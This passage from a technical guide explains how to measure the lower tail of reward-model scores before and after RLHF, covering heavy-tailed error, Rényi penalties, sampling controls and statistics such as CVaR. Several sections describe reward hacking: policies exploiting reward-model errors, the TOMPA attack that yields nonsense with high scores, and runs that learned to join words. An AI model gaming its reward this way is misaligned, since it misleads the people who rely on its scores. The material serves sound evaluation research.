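| Threshold t | Share above t, before | Share above t, after | Rise in mean | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are what the reference policy would have written, yet the mean has risen by 15 points. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by an amount m requires a KL divergence of m²/2, so a divergence of 0.0003 raises it by only 0.02 points.

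If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost nothing in quality and poor responses stay poor, because Kwa and colleagues also prove that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can't move far when the KL divergence is close to zero. The new score distribution even dominates the old one, since probability has moved only from lower scores to higher ones. Checking the median score would reveal the problem at once, because it would hardly have moved.

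The formula for the ideal policy doesn't apply to heavy-tailed scores, because Z(x) is infinite and no best policy exists. The theorem shows that bad policies with excellent numbers exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which might still improve quality. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, as some RLHF implementations do by adjusting β during training. Bounding the reward would prevent the failure, but clipping removes real information if very large differences in quality exist.

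For light-tailed errors, their result is more reassuring. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. But independence is a strong condition, and they say real reward models seem to violate it. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but responses of middling quality have large errors and all others have none. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly selects middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, so quality stops improving. They say this kind of dependence likely explains why earlier experiments found that too much optimisation made responses worse, even though reward models look light-tailed.

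Kwa and colleagues tested whether scores from two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, look light-tailed. They first scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Pythia's scores were close to a bell curve. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. They then had Starling score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to what happens in RLHF, and these scores looked light-tailed. Their histogram had its longer tail at the low end. This is not good evidence about lower tails after RLHF, even though Meta trained Llama's chat models with RLHF, because each text began with five random tokens and there is no matching histogram from before training.

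Sampling can miss very rare events, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found wasn't worth exploiting, because a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. If scores followed a bell curve, the same divergence would be enough to raise the mean by more than five standard deviations. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and both reward models are old, so this is modest evidence that ordinary RLHF avoids the problem.

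Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Their contribution is a penalty that would still work if the scores were heavy-tailed. It replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1:

D_α( π ‖ π_ref ) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^(α − 1) ]

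KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the trained policy's responses, so a response that has become a trillion times more common adds little if it is still rare. Rényi divergence is based on the average of a power of the ratio over the same responses, so that response can add a lot. In the worked case above, moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raised the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 11.5 to 18.4.

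They prove that for any fixed Rényi divergence, the rise in mean score has a finite limit. The proof requires the probability of an extreme score t to fall at least as fast as a decaying exponential of some positive power of t, however small. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but the 1/t³ tail in the worked case is too heavy. They obtain a similar limit for best-of-n sampling, where the reference policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. Both limits contain constants that remain even when the policy hasn't moved, so they rule out an unlimited rise in the mean score but don't predict how far it will rise. Because the limits apply only to the reward model's score, they don't ensure that the responses are good.

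Ordinary reward models' scores didn't have heavy tails, so Zhang and colleagues created them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model's scores after raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With power 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed while the training score kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores rose and levelled off.

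All runs used the same penalty coefficient, which weakens the comparison. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same coefficient restrains the policy more when the penalty uses Rényi divergence. Part of the added stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

A further experiment left the scores unaltered and used an attack called TOMPA. The attack passes the policy's token numbers, without the prompt, to a reward model with a different vocabulary, so the policy can find nonsense that happens to score well. The KL penalty left a heavier upper tail, and scores from a separate reward model first rose and then fell. The Rényi penalties reduced both effects. Heavy upper tails can therefore arise when a policy exploits a reward model, at least in a setup that makes this easy. Poor responses with high scores do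 occur in ordinary RLHF, but in the published cases the scores aren't so extreme that a few of them largely determine the mean.

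## Collecting scores that can be compared before and after training

Scores from before and after training can be compared fairly only if the policy is the only thing that changed. Differences in the prompts, the sampling temperature or the format of the reward model's input can hide a tail of poor responses or create the appearance of one.

### Choosing the prompts

The comparison needs a set of prompts that no stage of training will use, with both policies run on all of them, because the tail on the training prompts may differ from the one users will see. When Zheng and colleagues compared their PPO-trained models with the supervised ones, their human evaluators saw only responses to prompts left out of training.

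Both policies must answer the same prompts because reward models score responses to some kinds of prompt much lower than others, as Chang and colleagues found with their three collections. If the lowest-scoring collection supplied 5% of the prompts before training and 2% afterwards, the lower tail would shrink even if the policy had not changed.

Prompts are best labeled by type before anyone looks at the scores. Useful labels include the subject, the collection the prompt came from and whether a good response would be a refusal. The labels let you recalculate the tail for a different mix of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) warns that models that do well on average can still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs, and that these inputs can become much more common after deployment. For example, if a policy fails on 20% of legal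 questions and 1% of everything else, its overall failure rate is 1.4% when legal questions are 2% of the prompts, but 4.8% when they are 20%.

### Sampling from both policies

Sampling several responses per prompt, with the same number from the reference policy and the trained policy, shows whether failures are spread across many prompts or concentrated on a few. For example, if every response to 500 prompts has a 1% chance of failure, eight responses per prompt will give about 40 failures, spread over about 39 prompts. If five prompts fail every time and the others never do, there will also be 40 failures, but all on those five prompts. With one response per prompt, both cases would give about five failures, each on a different prompt, and you could not tell them apart.

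The number of responses per prompt must be the same before and after training, because the lowest score in a larger sample tends to be lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below it. If you took eight responses per prompt before training and 100 afterwards, the worst response would seem to have become much worse even if training had changed nothing.

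Responses should also be sampled at the same temperature before and after training. Sampling at temperature T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours the likelier words. Suppose a response goes wrong if the policy picks a word that has a probability of 1% at temperature 1 over one that has 99%. At a temperature of 0.7, the default in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a widely used training tool, the bad word's probability falls to 0.14%. Sampling at 1 before training and 0.7 afterwards would therefore make this failure seven times rarer even if training had changed nothing.

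Some sampling settings remove rare failures altogether. For their evaluation, Zheng and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which picks only from the most probable words that together make up at least 90% of the probability. The 1% word would never appear. This is reasonable if users will get the model with the same settings, but the scores don't show what happens when someone changes them.

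The length limit should be the same for both policies and high enough that it rarely cuts off responses from either one. RLHF often makes responses longer, so a tight limit will cut off more of the trained policy's responses, and a cut-off response can get a very low score just because it is unfinished. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens in a reproduction of an early OpenAI project that used RLHF to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model calculates a number after every token, but its training adjusts only the number at the marker that ends the text. The numbers at other tokens are almost always negative, so a response cut off before the marker is likely to get a low score.

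In one of their examples, a summary ends with the words "leave me alone?" and scores 0.65 at the end marker. The number after "me" is −3.93. If the limit had cut the summary off there, it would have scored 4.6 points less because it lacked one word, a question mark and the end marker.

Finally, both policies need the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) and the same chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If either differs, the change in scores will include the effect of that difference as well as the effect of training.

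### How many samples a rare failure needs

If each response to a prompt fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure probability | Chance of seeing one in 8 samples | Chance of seeing one in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

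Eight samples of a prompt will therefore usually miss a failure that occurs in 1% of responses. Over 500 such prompts, you would have 4,000 responses and almost certainly see some failures, but you would see none on more than 90% of the prompts. A few samples from each of many prompts are enough to estimate how common failures are overall, but not to identify which prompts are prone to them, unless those prompts fail often.

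Comparing the two policies only on prompts where the trained policy failed creates a false decline. Suppose both policies fail 1% of the time on every prompt, and each gets eight attempts per prompt. The trained policy's measured failure rate on each selected prompt is at least 12.5%, because a prompt is selected only if that policy failed on it at least once. The reference policy's rate on the same prompts is still about 1%. A fair comparison on suspicious prompts uses only new responses drawn from both policies.

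In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to failures too rare for any sample of practical size to catch. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Many prompts had small but non-zero probabilities, including some that the model refused on most attempts. To forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts, they convert each probability p to −log(−log p) and take the ten highest values. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each value, and extend the line.

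In one study, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They warn that the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are in the small set, because the line used for each forecast is fitted to only ten values.

The method is harder to apply to low reward scores. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword directly from the model's word probabilities. Many different texts can receive a low score, so you would have to estimate the probability of a low score by sampling. If a prompt had no failures in eight samples, the estimate would be zero, and the conversion has no finite value at zero. You would need hundreds of samples on at least the riskiest prompts before fitting a line.

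### Scoring the responses

Scoring every response with the same saved version, or checkpoint, of the reward model keeps the scores comparable. Retraining a reward model can shift its zero even if the recipe stays the same. Huang and colleagues trained each size of reward model with four different random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the mean score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, while the scores from a single model typically had a spread of 1.4 points. Comparing scores from two of these models could make a policy look much better or worse when it hadn't changed. If the "before" scores came from an older checkpoint, rescoring the saved responses with the current one fixes the mismatch.

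Small changes to the reward model's input format can also affect its scores a great deal. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on short test items, then rescored the items with an instruction that matched the task. On one set of items, the models' results rose from a range of 0.417–0.585 to 0.693–0.787. On another, one model's score gap between two kinds of response went from 0.234 to −1.926, which reversed its preference.

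A consistent template can't prevent format effects that come from the response itself. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the wording or layout of prompts and responses in ways meant to preserve which response was better. In the mathematics problems they used, every correct solution gave its final answer in a box and every wrong one gave it under a heading. When they swapped the two layouts, one reward model's ranking accuracy dropped from above 95% to 73%. A policy that learned to put its answers in boxes could therefore score higher without getting better at mathematics.

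The scores to compare are the reward model's raw scores, before the pipeline subtracts the KL penalty. Hugging Face's tool logs the mean raw score as "scores" and the mean penalised reward as "rlhf_reward". The reference policy's KL penalty is zero, because the penalty measures divergence from that policy, so comparing its scores with the trained policy's penalised rewards makes training look less effective than it was.

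The penalty can also hide bad responses to a prompt. The formula for the ideal policy implies that, under ideal training, every response to a prompt would get the same penalised reward, β · log Z(x). A bad response has become rarer, so its penalty is negative, and subtracting it raises the response's score to that same value. A histogram of penalised rewards would therefore not show the tail of bad responses to a prompt.

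Pipelines often adjust the scores of unfinished responses as well. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes early OpenAI code that gives a fixed score of −1 to any response without a full stop in the right place. Hugging Face's current tool can instead subtract a constant from responses that lack an end marker. An unfinished response with a raw score of −4 would become −1 under the first rule, which shortens the tail, or −5 under the second with a constant of 1, which lengthens it. Scores for a comparison are therefore best collected with both rules switched off.

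The next step is to score all the responses again with a second reward model that took no part in training, because the policy may have learned to exploit the first model's errors, and the first model's scores alone can't reveal that. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the policy learned to run words together without spaces. The KL-penalised reward rose higher in these runs than in the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

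A second reward model is most likely to catch such failures if it was built from a different language model and trained on different comparisons, though it may still share some of the first one's errors. Its scores also have their own zero and scale, so its scores from before and after training can be compared with each other, but the two models' raw scores shouldn't be averaged.

### Putting scores on a common scale

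Normalisation makes scores easier to read by subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s:

z = (r − m) / s

The early OpenAI code calculates m and s from the reference policy's responses, so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Huang and colleagues only shift the scores, so that the human-written summaries score 0 on average. Either method is fine for reading a tail, as long as you calculate m and s once and use the same values for both policies.

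Normalising each policy's scores with its own mean and standard deviation would erase the changes you are looking for. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 afterwards. The 5% quantile falls from −1.64 to −2.29, but after separate normalisation it is −1.64 in both cases.

Scores from a training log often have this problem. PPO-max, the version of PPO that Zheng and colleagues recommend, normalises rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, which change during training. The same raw score can therefore become a different number at step 100 and at step 10,000. Some pipelines also "whiten" rewards, or rescale them by the standard deviation of the current small batch, so a response's number depends on the other responses in its batch.

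Dividing by s also changes what a one-point gap means. If s is 1.5, a normalised gap of 1 is a raw gap of 1.5, for which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 82% of labellers would favour the higher-scoring response, rather than the 73% it predicts for a raw gap of 1. Neither step removes the arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, but comparing the two policies' responses to the same prompt does.

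Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit itself. In one setting, Zheng and colleagues clipped normalised rewards at ±0.3. If the normalised scores follow a bell curve, 38% of them lie below −0.3, so the 1% quantile, the 5% quantile and the mean of the worst 5% would all be −0.3, however bad the worst responses were. You can't recover the original scores from clipped ones, so you need the raw scores or a new scoring run.

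A sigmoid, the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, maps scores to between 0 and 1. It turns −2 into 0.119 and −6 into 0.002, so a fall of 4 points becomes a fall of 0.117. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the tail contains the same responses, but it distorts CVaR by shrinking the differences between very low scores. You can recover the original score with r = log( v / (1 − v) ), where v is the sigmoid's output, if v was saved with enough decimal places. With two decimal places, −6 and −9 are both saved as 0.00.

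### What to record beside each score

Save the full text of every response, so that you can read it and score it again, along with the sampling settings and the following details:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Prompt identity and type | Matches the two policies' responses to the same prompt and shows whether one type fills the tail |
| Length in tokens | Helps to check whether the reward model simply favours longer responses |
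| Whether the response reached its end marker | Separates unfinished responses from poor ones |
| Whether it is a refusal | Finds correct refusals that scored low for being unhelpful |
| Log ratio of the two policies' probabilities | Shows how much more or less likely training made this response |
| Perplexity | Shows how predictable the text is to the policy |

The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio. The log ratio for one response is calculated by subtracting the reference policy's log probability from the trained policy's for each token, then adding up the differences. In an example from Hugging Face's 2023 guide, the differences for three tokens are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. They add up to about 0.26, so the trained policy is about 1.3 times as likely to write that response. The probabilities should be calculated at the sampling temperature. When Hugging Face left out the temperature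 in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance suffered.

These records are also useful for monitoring the training run. In their study of PPO, Zheng and colleagues found that perplexity, response length and KL divergence were better indicators of training stability than the reward or the training loss. In the run that ended in pattern collapse, the loss converged steadily, while the other three measures changed markedly when the reward scores stopped matching human judgements.

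The two failed summarisation runs fit this finding. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85, which Huang and colleagues considered high. But neither study gives a threshold that separates good runs from bad ones. Zheng and colleagues also found that length and perplexity changed early in training in every version of PPO they tried, including the stable ones. They suspect this reflects a bias in the reward model. A change in length is therefore a reason to read some responses, but it does not prove that training has failed.

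Training tools usually report these measures as averages, which can hide a small group of bad responses just as the mean score can. If 1% of responses had a log ratio of 200 and the rest had 0, the average would be only 2. If you stored the values for each response, you could find that 1% by sorting.

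## Measuring the lower tail

Suppose a policy answers ten prompts once before RLHF and once after, and the same reward model scores all twenty responses. Sorted from lowest to highest, the scores are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After | −5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
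| After minus before | −4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean rises from 1.0 to 1.3 and the median from 1 to 2. But one response now scores −5, while the lowest score before training was −1. Some statistics don't reflect that response, including some designed for tails.

### Summarising the worst scores

The simplest statistic is the share of scores below a threshold t. With t at −2, the share rises from 0 to 10%. With t at 0 it stays at 10%, and with t at 1 it falls from 30% to 20%. The same data can therefore show a decline, no change or an improvement, so it is best to fix the threshold before looking at the trained policy's scores. The share is also the same whether the worst response scores −3 or −30.

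The choice of quantile can also change the conclusion. The 20% quantile is 0 both before and after training, while the 10% quantile falls from −1 to −5.

CVaR registers the −5 even at 20%, because it averages the whole tail. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, use that name for the same quantity. To estimate it, sort the scores so that s(1) is the lowest, let w be the whole-number part of nα, and calculate

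CVaR_α = ( s(1) + s(2) + … + s(w) ) / w

Acerbi and Tasche put a minus sign in front because they measure financial losses. For the ten scores, the 20% CVaR falls from −0.5 to −2.5.

A common shortcut is to average every score at or below the quantile, but this can include too many scores when several are tied at the quantile. Before training, three scores are at or below 0, so the shortcut averages the worst 30% and gives −0.33 instead of −0.5. Ties are common if a pipeline clips its scores. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) compares several definitions of expected shortfall and finds that most agree for continuous distributions but can differ when a distribution has jumps.

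CVaR has another advantage when a reward is the sum of several parts. Suppose that, out of ten responses, one scores −10 for helpfulness, another scores −10 for safety, and all other scores are 0. The 20% quantile is 0 for each part but −10 for the sum. The 20% CVaR is −5 for each part and −10 for the sum. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the CVaR of a sum is never lower than the sum of the separate CVaRs, which is not always true of quantiles. You can therefore add the CVaRs of the parts to get a floor for the CVaR of the total.

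A single response can dominate CVaR. Whether CVaR falls or rises can also depend on the choice of α. For the ten scores, it falls for every α below 60% and rises for every α above 70%.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare social harm in 11 language models' responses to 901 sensitive prompts, with three other language models as judges. Higher scores meant more harm, so CVaR was the average of the highest 5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same mean harm, 0.46 and 0.45, but their highest 5% averaged 3.50 for Gemini and 3.78 for Claude.

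The mean and the CVaR disagreed only on the order of that pair and ranked the other nine models identically, so on these prompts using the tail changed the ranking less than the paper's argument against averages might suggest. Each tail contained only about 45 prompts, and two of the three judges were among the models tested. Abhishek and colleagues advise sorting models into tiers of risk, because the error bars are too wide to separate some models with adjacent ranks.

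### Comparing scores along the whole range

The last row of the opening table is a quantile-difference curve, which statisticians call a shift function:

D(q) = Q_after(q) − Q_before(q)

Q(q) is the score at quantile q, and the curve shows how much Q(q) changed after training at each q. Wilcox and Rousselet (2023), in *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions*, cite work on this kind of comparison dating back to Doksum and Sievers in 1976. A flat curve means that training moved the whole distribution by the same amount. An upward slope means that the scores are more spread out than before. *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* uses the same interpretation for brain measurements. For the ten scores, the curve is mostly at 1 but drops to −4 at the left end.

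The curve distinguishes a group that improved less than the rest from one that got worse. In the earlier example of unequal gains, the histogram developed a lower tail although every quantile rose, so the curve would slope upwards but stay above zero.

In a small sample, each point on the curve depends on one or two scores, which makes it jumpy. Wilcox and Rousselet prefer the Harrell-Davis estimator, a weighted average of all the sorted scores:

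Q(q) = W₁·s(1) + W₂·s(2) + … + Wₙ·s(n)

The weight Wᵢ is the probability that a beta distribution with parameters (n + 1)q and (n + 1)(1 − q) assigns to the interval from (i − 1)/n to i/n. For the 20% quantile of ten scores, the three lowest scores get weights of about 21%, 35% and 25%. The estimate falls from about 0 before training to −0.4 after, while the simple 20% quantile doesn't change.

In their simulations, this estimator handled tied scores much better than the default method in R, a statistics program. But it gave too many false alarms at the lowest and highest deciles when each group had only 20 scores. They tested nothing more extreme than the 10% quantile, so their results don't show how well the method works at 1%.

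First-order stochastic dominance requires D(q) to be zero or higher everywhere, so the trained policy fails at the first position. However, a yes-or-no check is too strict for samples. Suppose training leaves the worst 5% of the distribution unchanged and improves everything else. If you draw 1,000 responses from each policy, the lowest of the 2,000 scores will come from the trained policy about half the time, and the check will fail whenever it does.

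It is more informative to measure the size of the violation. Chittepu and colleagues add up the gaps at the quantiles where one distribution falls short of the other:

V = average over q of max( 0, Q_before(q) − Q_after(q) )

Here the only shortfall is 4 points on a tenth of the scores, so V is 0.4. In the other direction, seven positions improve by 1 point, which gives 0.7. The two figures should be reported separately because, for any two distributions, subtracting them gives only the change in the mean, which here is a rise of 0.3.

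Chittepu and colleagues use such a difference to compare the harmfulness of trained models, and their results show why one number isn't enough. One model they trained to avoid the worst outcomes was worse than the baseline by 12.5 on average cost but better by 56.6 when only the high-cost quantiles counted, so neither model's distribution can have dominated the other's. The two figures are on different scales because the researchers left the weights unnormalised.

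The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a popular test for any difference between two distributions, uses the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves. It is a poor choice for detecting rare failures. For the ten scores, the largest gap is 0.3 and comes from the improvement in the middle, while the drop to −5 produces a gap of only 0.1. If 1% of responses collapsed and the rest stayed the same, the gap could not exceed 0.01, and you would need about 37,000 independent responses from each policy for a gap of that size to be significant at the 5% level.

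*The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) studies tests that detect a difference between two distributions and show where it is. When the researchers shifted a bell curve by 0.3, most of these tests detected the shift more often than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and one based on quantile regression detected it most often. That experiment moved the whole curve, so it gives no direct evidence about changes confined to a tail.

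### Comparing scores prompt by prompt

All the statistics so far would be the same if you shuffled the prompts. Here are two ways in which the same ten "after" scores could belong to the same ten prompts:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After, case A | −5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
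| After, case B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |

In case A, one prompt loses 4 points and no other prompt loses anything. In case B, three prompts lose 1, 2 and 7 points. You can tell them apart only by calculating the paired change for each prompt:

dᵢ = s_after,ᵢ − s_before,ᵢ

The mean of the worst 20% of these changes is −2 in case A and −4.5 in case B. Each prompt's arbitrary constant cancels when we compute the change, but so does any sign that a prompt's responses were bad before training and stayed equally bad, because the change is zero.

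Some large losses will appear even if training did nothing, because each score comes from one random response. The paired changes between two separate sets of responses from the reference policy show how large these chance losses are. Only losses beyond that range are evidence that training lowered scores.

Pairing also reduces the uncertainty of the mean change, as long as the two policies tend to score high and low on the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as the standard deviation of the paired changes divided by √n. The standard error is 0.50 in case A, compared with 0.83 if you ignore the pairing. It is 1.00 in case B, where the lowest prompts became the highest. You can't distinguish the 0.3 rise in the mean from chance in either case.

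Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing the models' results on each problem lowers that threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

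That last step works for the mean and the prompt tail but not for the response tail, because averaging eight responses to a prompt can hide the one that failed. A method from psychology keeps the responses separate. *The relationship between self, value-based reward, and emotion prioritisation effects* calculates quantile differences for each participant, then tests each quantile's differences across participants. In RLHF, you would sort the eight responses to each prompt by score before and after training, take the difference between the two lowest scores, the two second-lowest, and so on, and then compare each rank's differences across prompts.

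### Separating the response tail from the prompt tail

With several responses per prompt, you can split the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = variance of the prompt means + mean of the variances within prompts

In the first section's example, prompt P has scores of 4, 4 and −5, Q has three 1s, and R has three −2s. The nine scores together have a variance of 8. The prompt means of 1, 1 and −2 have a variance of 2, and the variances within prompts are 18, 0 and 0, with a mean of 6. So 75% of the total variance comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. Those differences are all in P, which the mean variance doesn't show, so it is worth looking at each prompt's variance as well.

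The two tails need separate statistics. For the prompt tail, the statistic is the CVaR of the prompt means. The worst third here is R alone, so the CVaR is −2. For the response tail, it is each prompt's lowest score minus that prompt's mean, which is −6 for P and 0 for Q and R. Only the first statistic depends on the prompts' constants, so it is safer for comparing two policies on the same prompts than for ranking prompts against one another.

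With few responses per prompt, the lowest-scoring prompts look worse than they are, because many of them scored low partly by chance. The variance of the observed prompt means is the true variance between prompts plus the within-prompt variance divided by K, the number of responses per prompt. Suppose the true variance between prompts is 1, the variance within them is 4, both distributions are normal, and K is 2. The observed means then have a variance of 3, and the worst 5% of prompts average 3.6 points below the overall mean. If you sampled new responses to those same prompts, they would average only about 1.2 points below it.

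Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't solve this. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so a question it sometimes got wrong is now wrong either always or never. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4.

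Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much of the tail one response per request can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most probable word at each step. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

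A language model judged which answers in these figures were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of requests as having at least one failure. The share of requests with at least one failure also grows with the number of samples, so it can be interpreted only alongside the estimated failure rate for each prompt.

### Plots that show a 1% tail

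A histogram is a poor way to look for a small tail. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses have very low scores, spread over five bars, while the tallest bar contains 150 responses. Each bar in the tail has about two responses, so on a plot 10 centimetres high it is just over a millimetre tall. Wider bars would be taller but make the tail harder to distinguish from the main body of scores.

A cumulative curve plots, for each score, the share of responses at or below it, so there is no bar width to choose. On a linear vertical axis, a tail that grows from 0.1% to 1% of responses raises the curve by less than 1% of the plot's height. On a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100%, each factor of ten takes up a third of the height, so the same growth raises the curve by a third of the plot. However, the far left of the curve depends on only a few responses, and the logarithmic axis makes an increase from one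 response to two look as large as an increase from 100 to 200.

Another option is a quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot, which plots the quantiles of one distribution against those of another. If the horizontal axis shows scores before training and the vertical axis shows scores after, identical distributions would lie on the diagonal. In the ten-score example, the first point is at (−1, −5), well below the diagonal. You can also plot scores against the quantiles of a bell curve. If the points bend below the line at the left end, the lower tail is longer than a bell curve's. That can happen simply because the prompts come from several collections with different average scores.

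### Skew, kurtosis and the shape of the tail

Skew and kurtosis compress the shape of a distribution into one number each. With m as the mean and s as the standard deviation, they are

skew = average of ( (score − m) / s )³
kurtosis = average of ( (score − m) / s )⁴

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Training changes the skew of the ten scores from −0.6 to −2.0 and the kurtosis from 2.2 to 5.9. Both changes reflect the new outlier, but neither shows that anything got worse. In the example of unequal gains, the skew became negative although no quantile fell. Kurtosis also can't distinguish a low tail from a high one, because reversing the sign of every score leaves it unchanged.

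Kurtosis is also hard to estimate. Wilcox and Rousselet drew 100,000 values from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and a true kurtosis of 113.9. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median estimate was 82, and 79% of the estimates were too low. For a distribution with an even heavier tail, estimates from samples of a million values ranged from 242 to 16,400.

The Hill estimator measures how quickly extreme values become rare, which matters for the theory of heavy tails in an earlier section. Take the k + 1 largest values x(1) ≥ x(2) ≥ … ≥ x(k+1), all positive, and calculate

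H = average of log( x(i) / x(k+1) ) for i from 1 to k

For a heavy tail, the probability of exceeding t falls roughly as t to the power −1/H. You repeat the calculation for many values of k and plot the results. Kwa and colleagues explain that the plot should level off if the distribution is heavy-tailed, but it did not for Starling's scores of Llama's texts. They also use a Q-Q plot against an exponential distribution, where a curve that bends downwards suggests a light tail and one that keeps getting steeper suggests a heavy tail.

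They studied the upper tail. To study the lower tail, you would first turn low scores into large positive numbers, for example by measuring how far each one is below a reference point. The result then depends on the point you choose. For the trained policy's ten scores, with k at 2, H is 1.32 if you measure down from a score of 2 and 0.90 if you measure down from 3. Ten scores are far too few for this estimator, but the choice of reference point would still affect the result in larger samples, because reward scores have no natural zero to measure from.

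A related plot shows the hazard rate, which is how quickly the remaining responses run out as you move further into the tail. A rising hazard means a tail lighter than an exponential one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) plots the hazard rate beside the histogram for four risk scores calculated on real chatbot conversations. All four had a rising hazard near the extreme end, beyond the range of the sample used for forecasting, so forecasts extrapolated from that sample would tend to overestimate the risk.

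Forecasts beyond the sample also depend on the assumed shape of the tail. When Jones and colleagues predicted the risk from the most dangerous prompt in a larger set, their method of extending a straight line had an average logarithmic error of 1.67, compared with 2.37 for a fitted lognormal distribution.

### How precise a tail measurement is

If 10 of 1,000 independent responses fail, the estimated failure rate is p = 1%. A Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of plausible rates:

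( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With z at 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 0.5% to 1.8%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ), gives 0.4% to 1.6%. With two failures its lower limit would be negative, and with none both limits would be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare failures the problem persists in larger samples, because the formula is reliable only when the number of failures is large.

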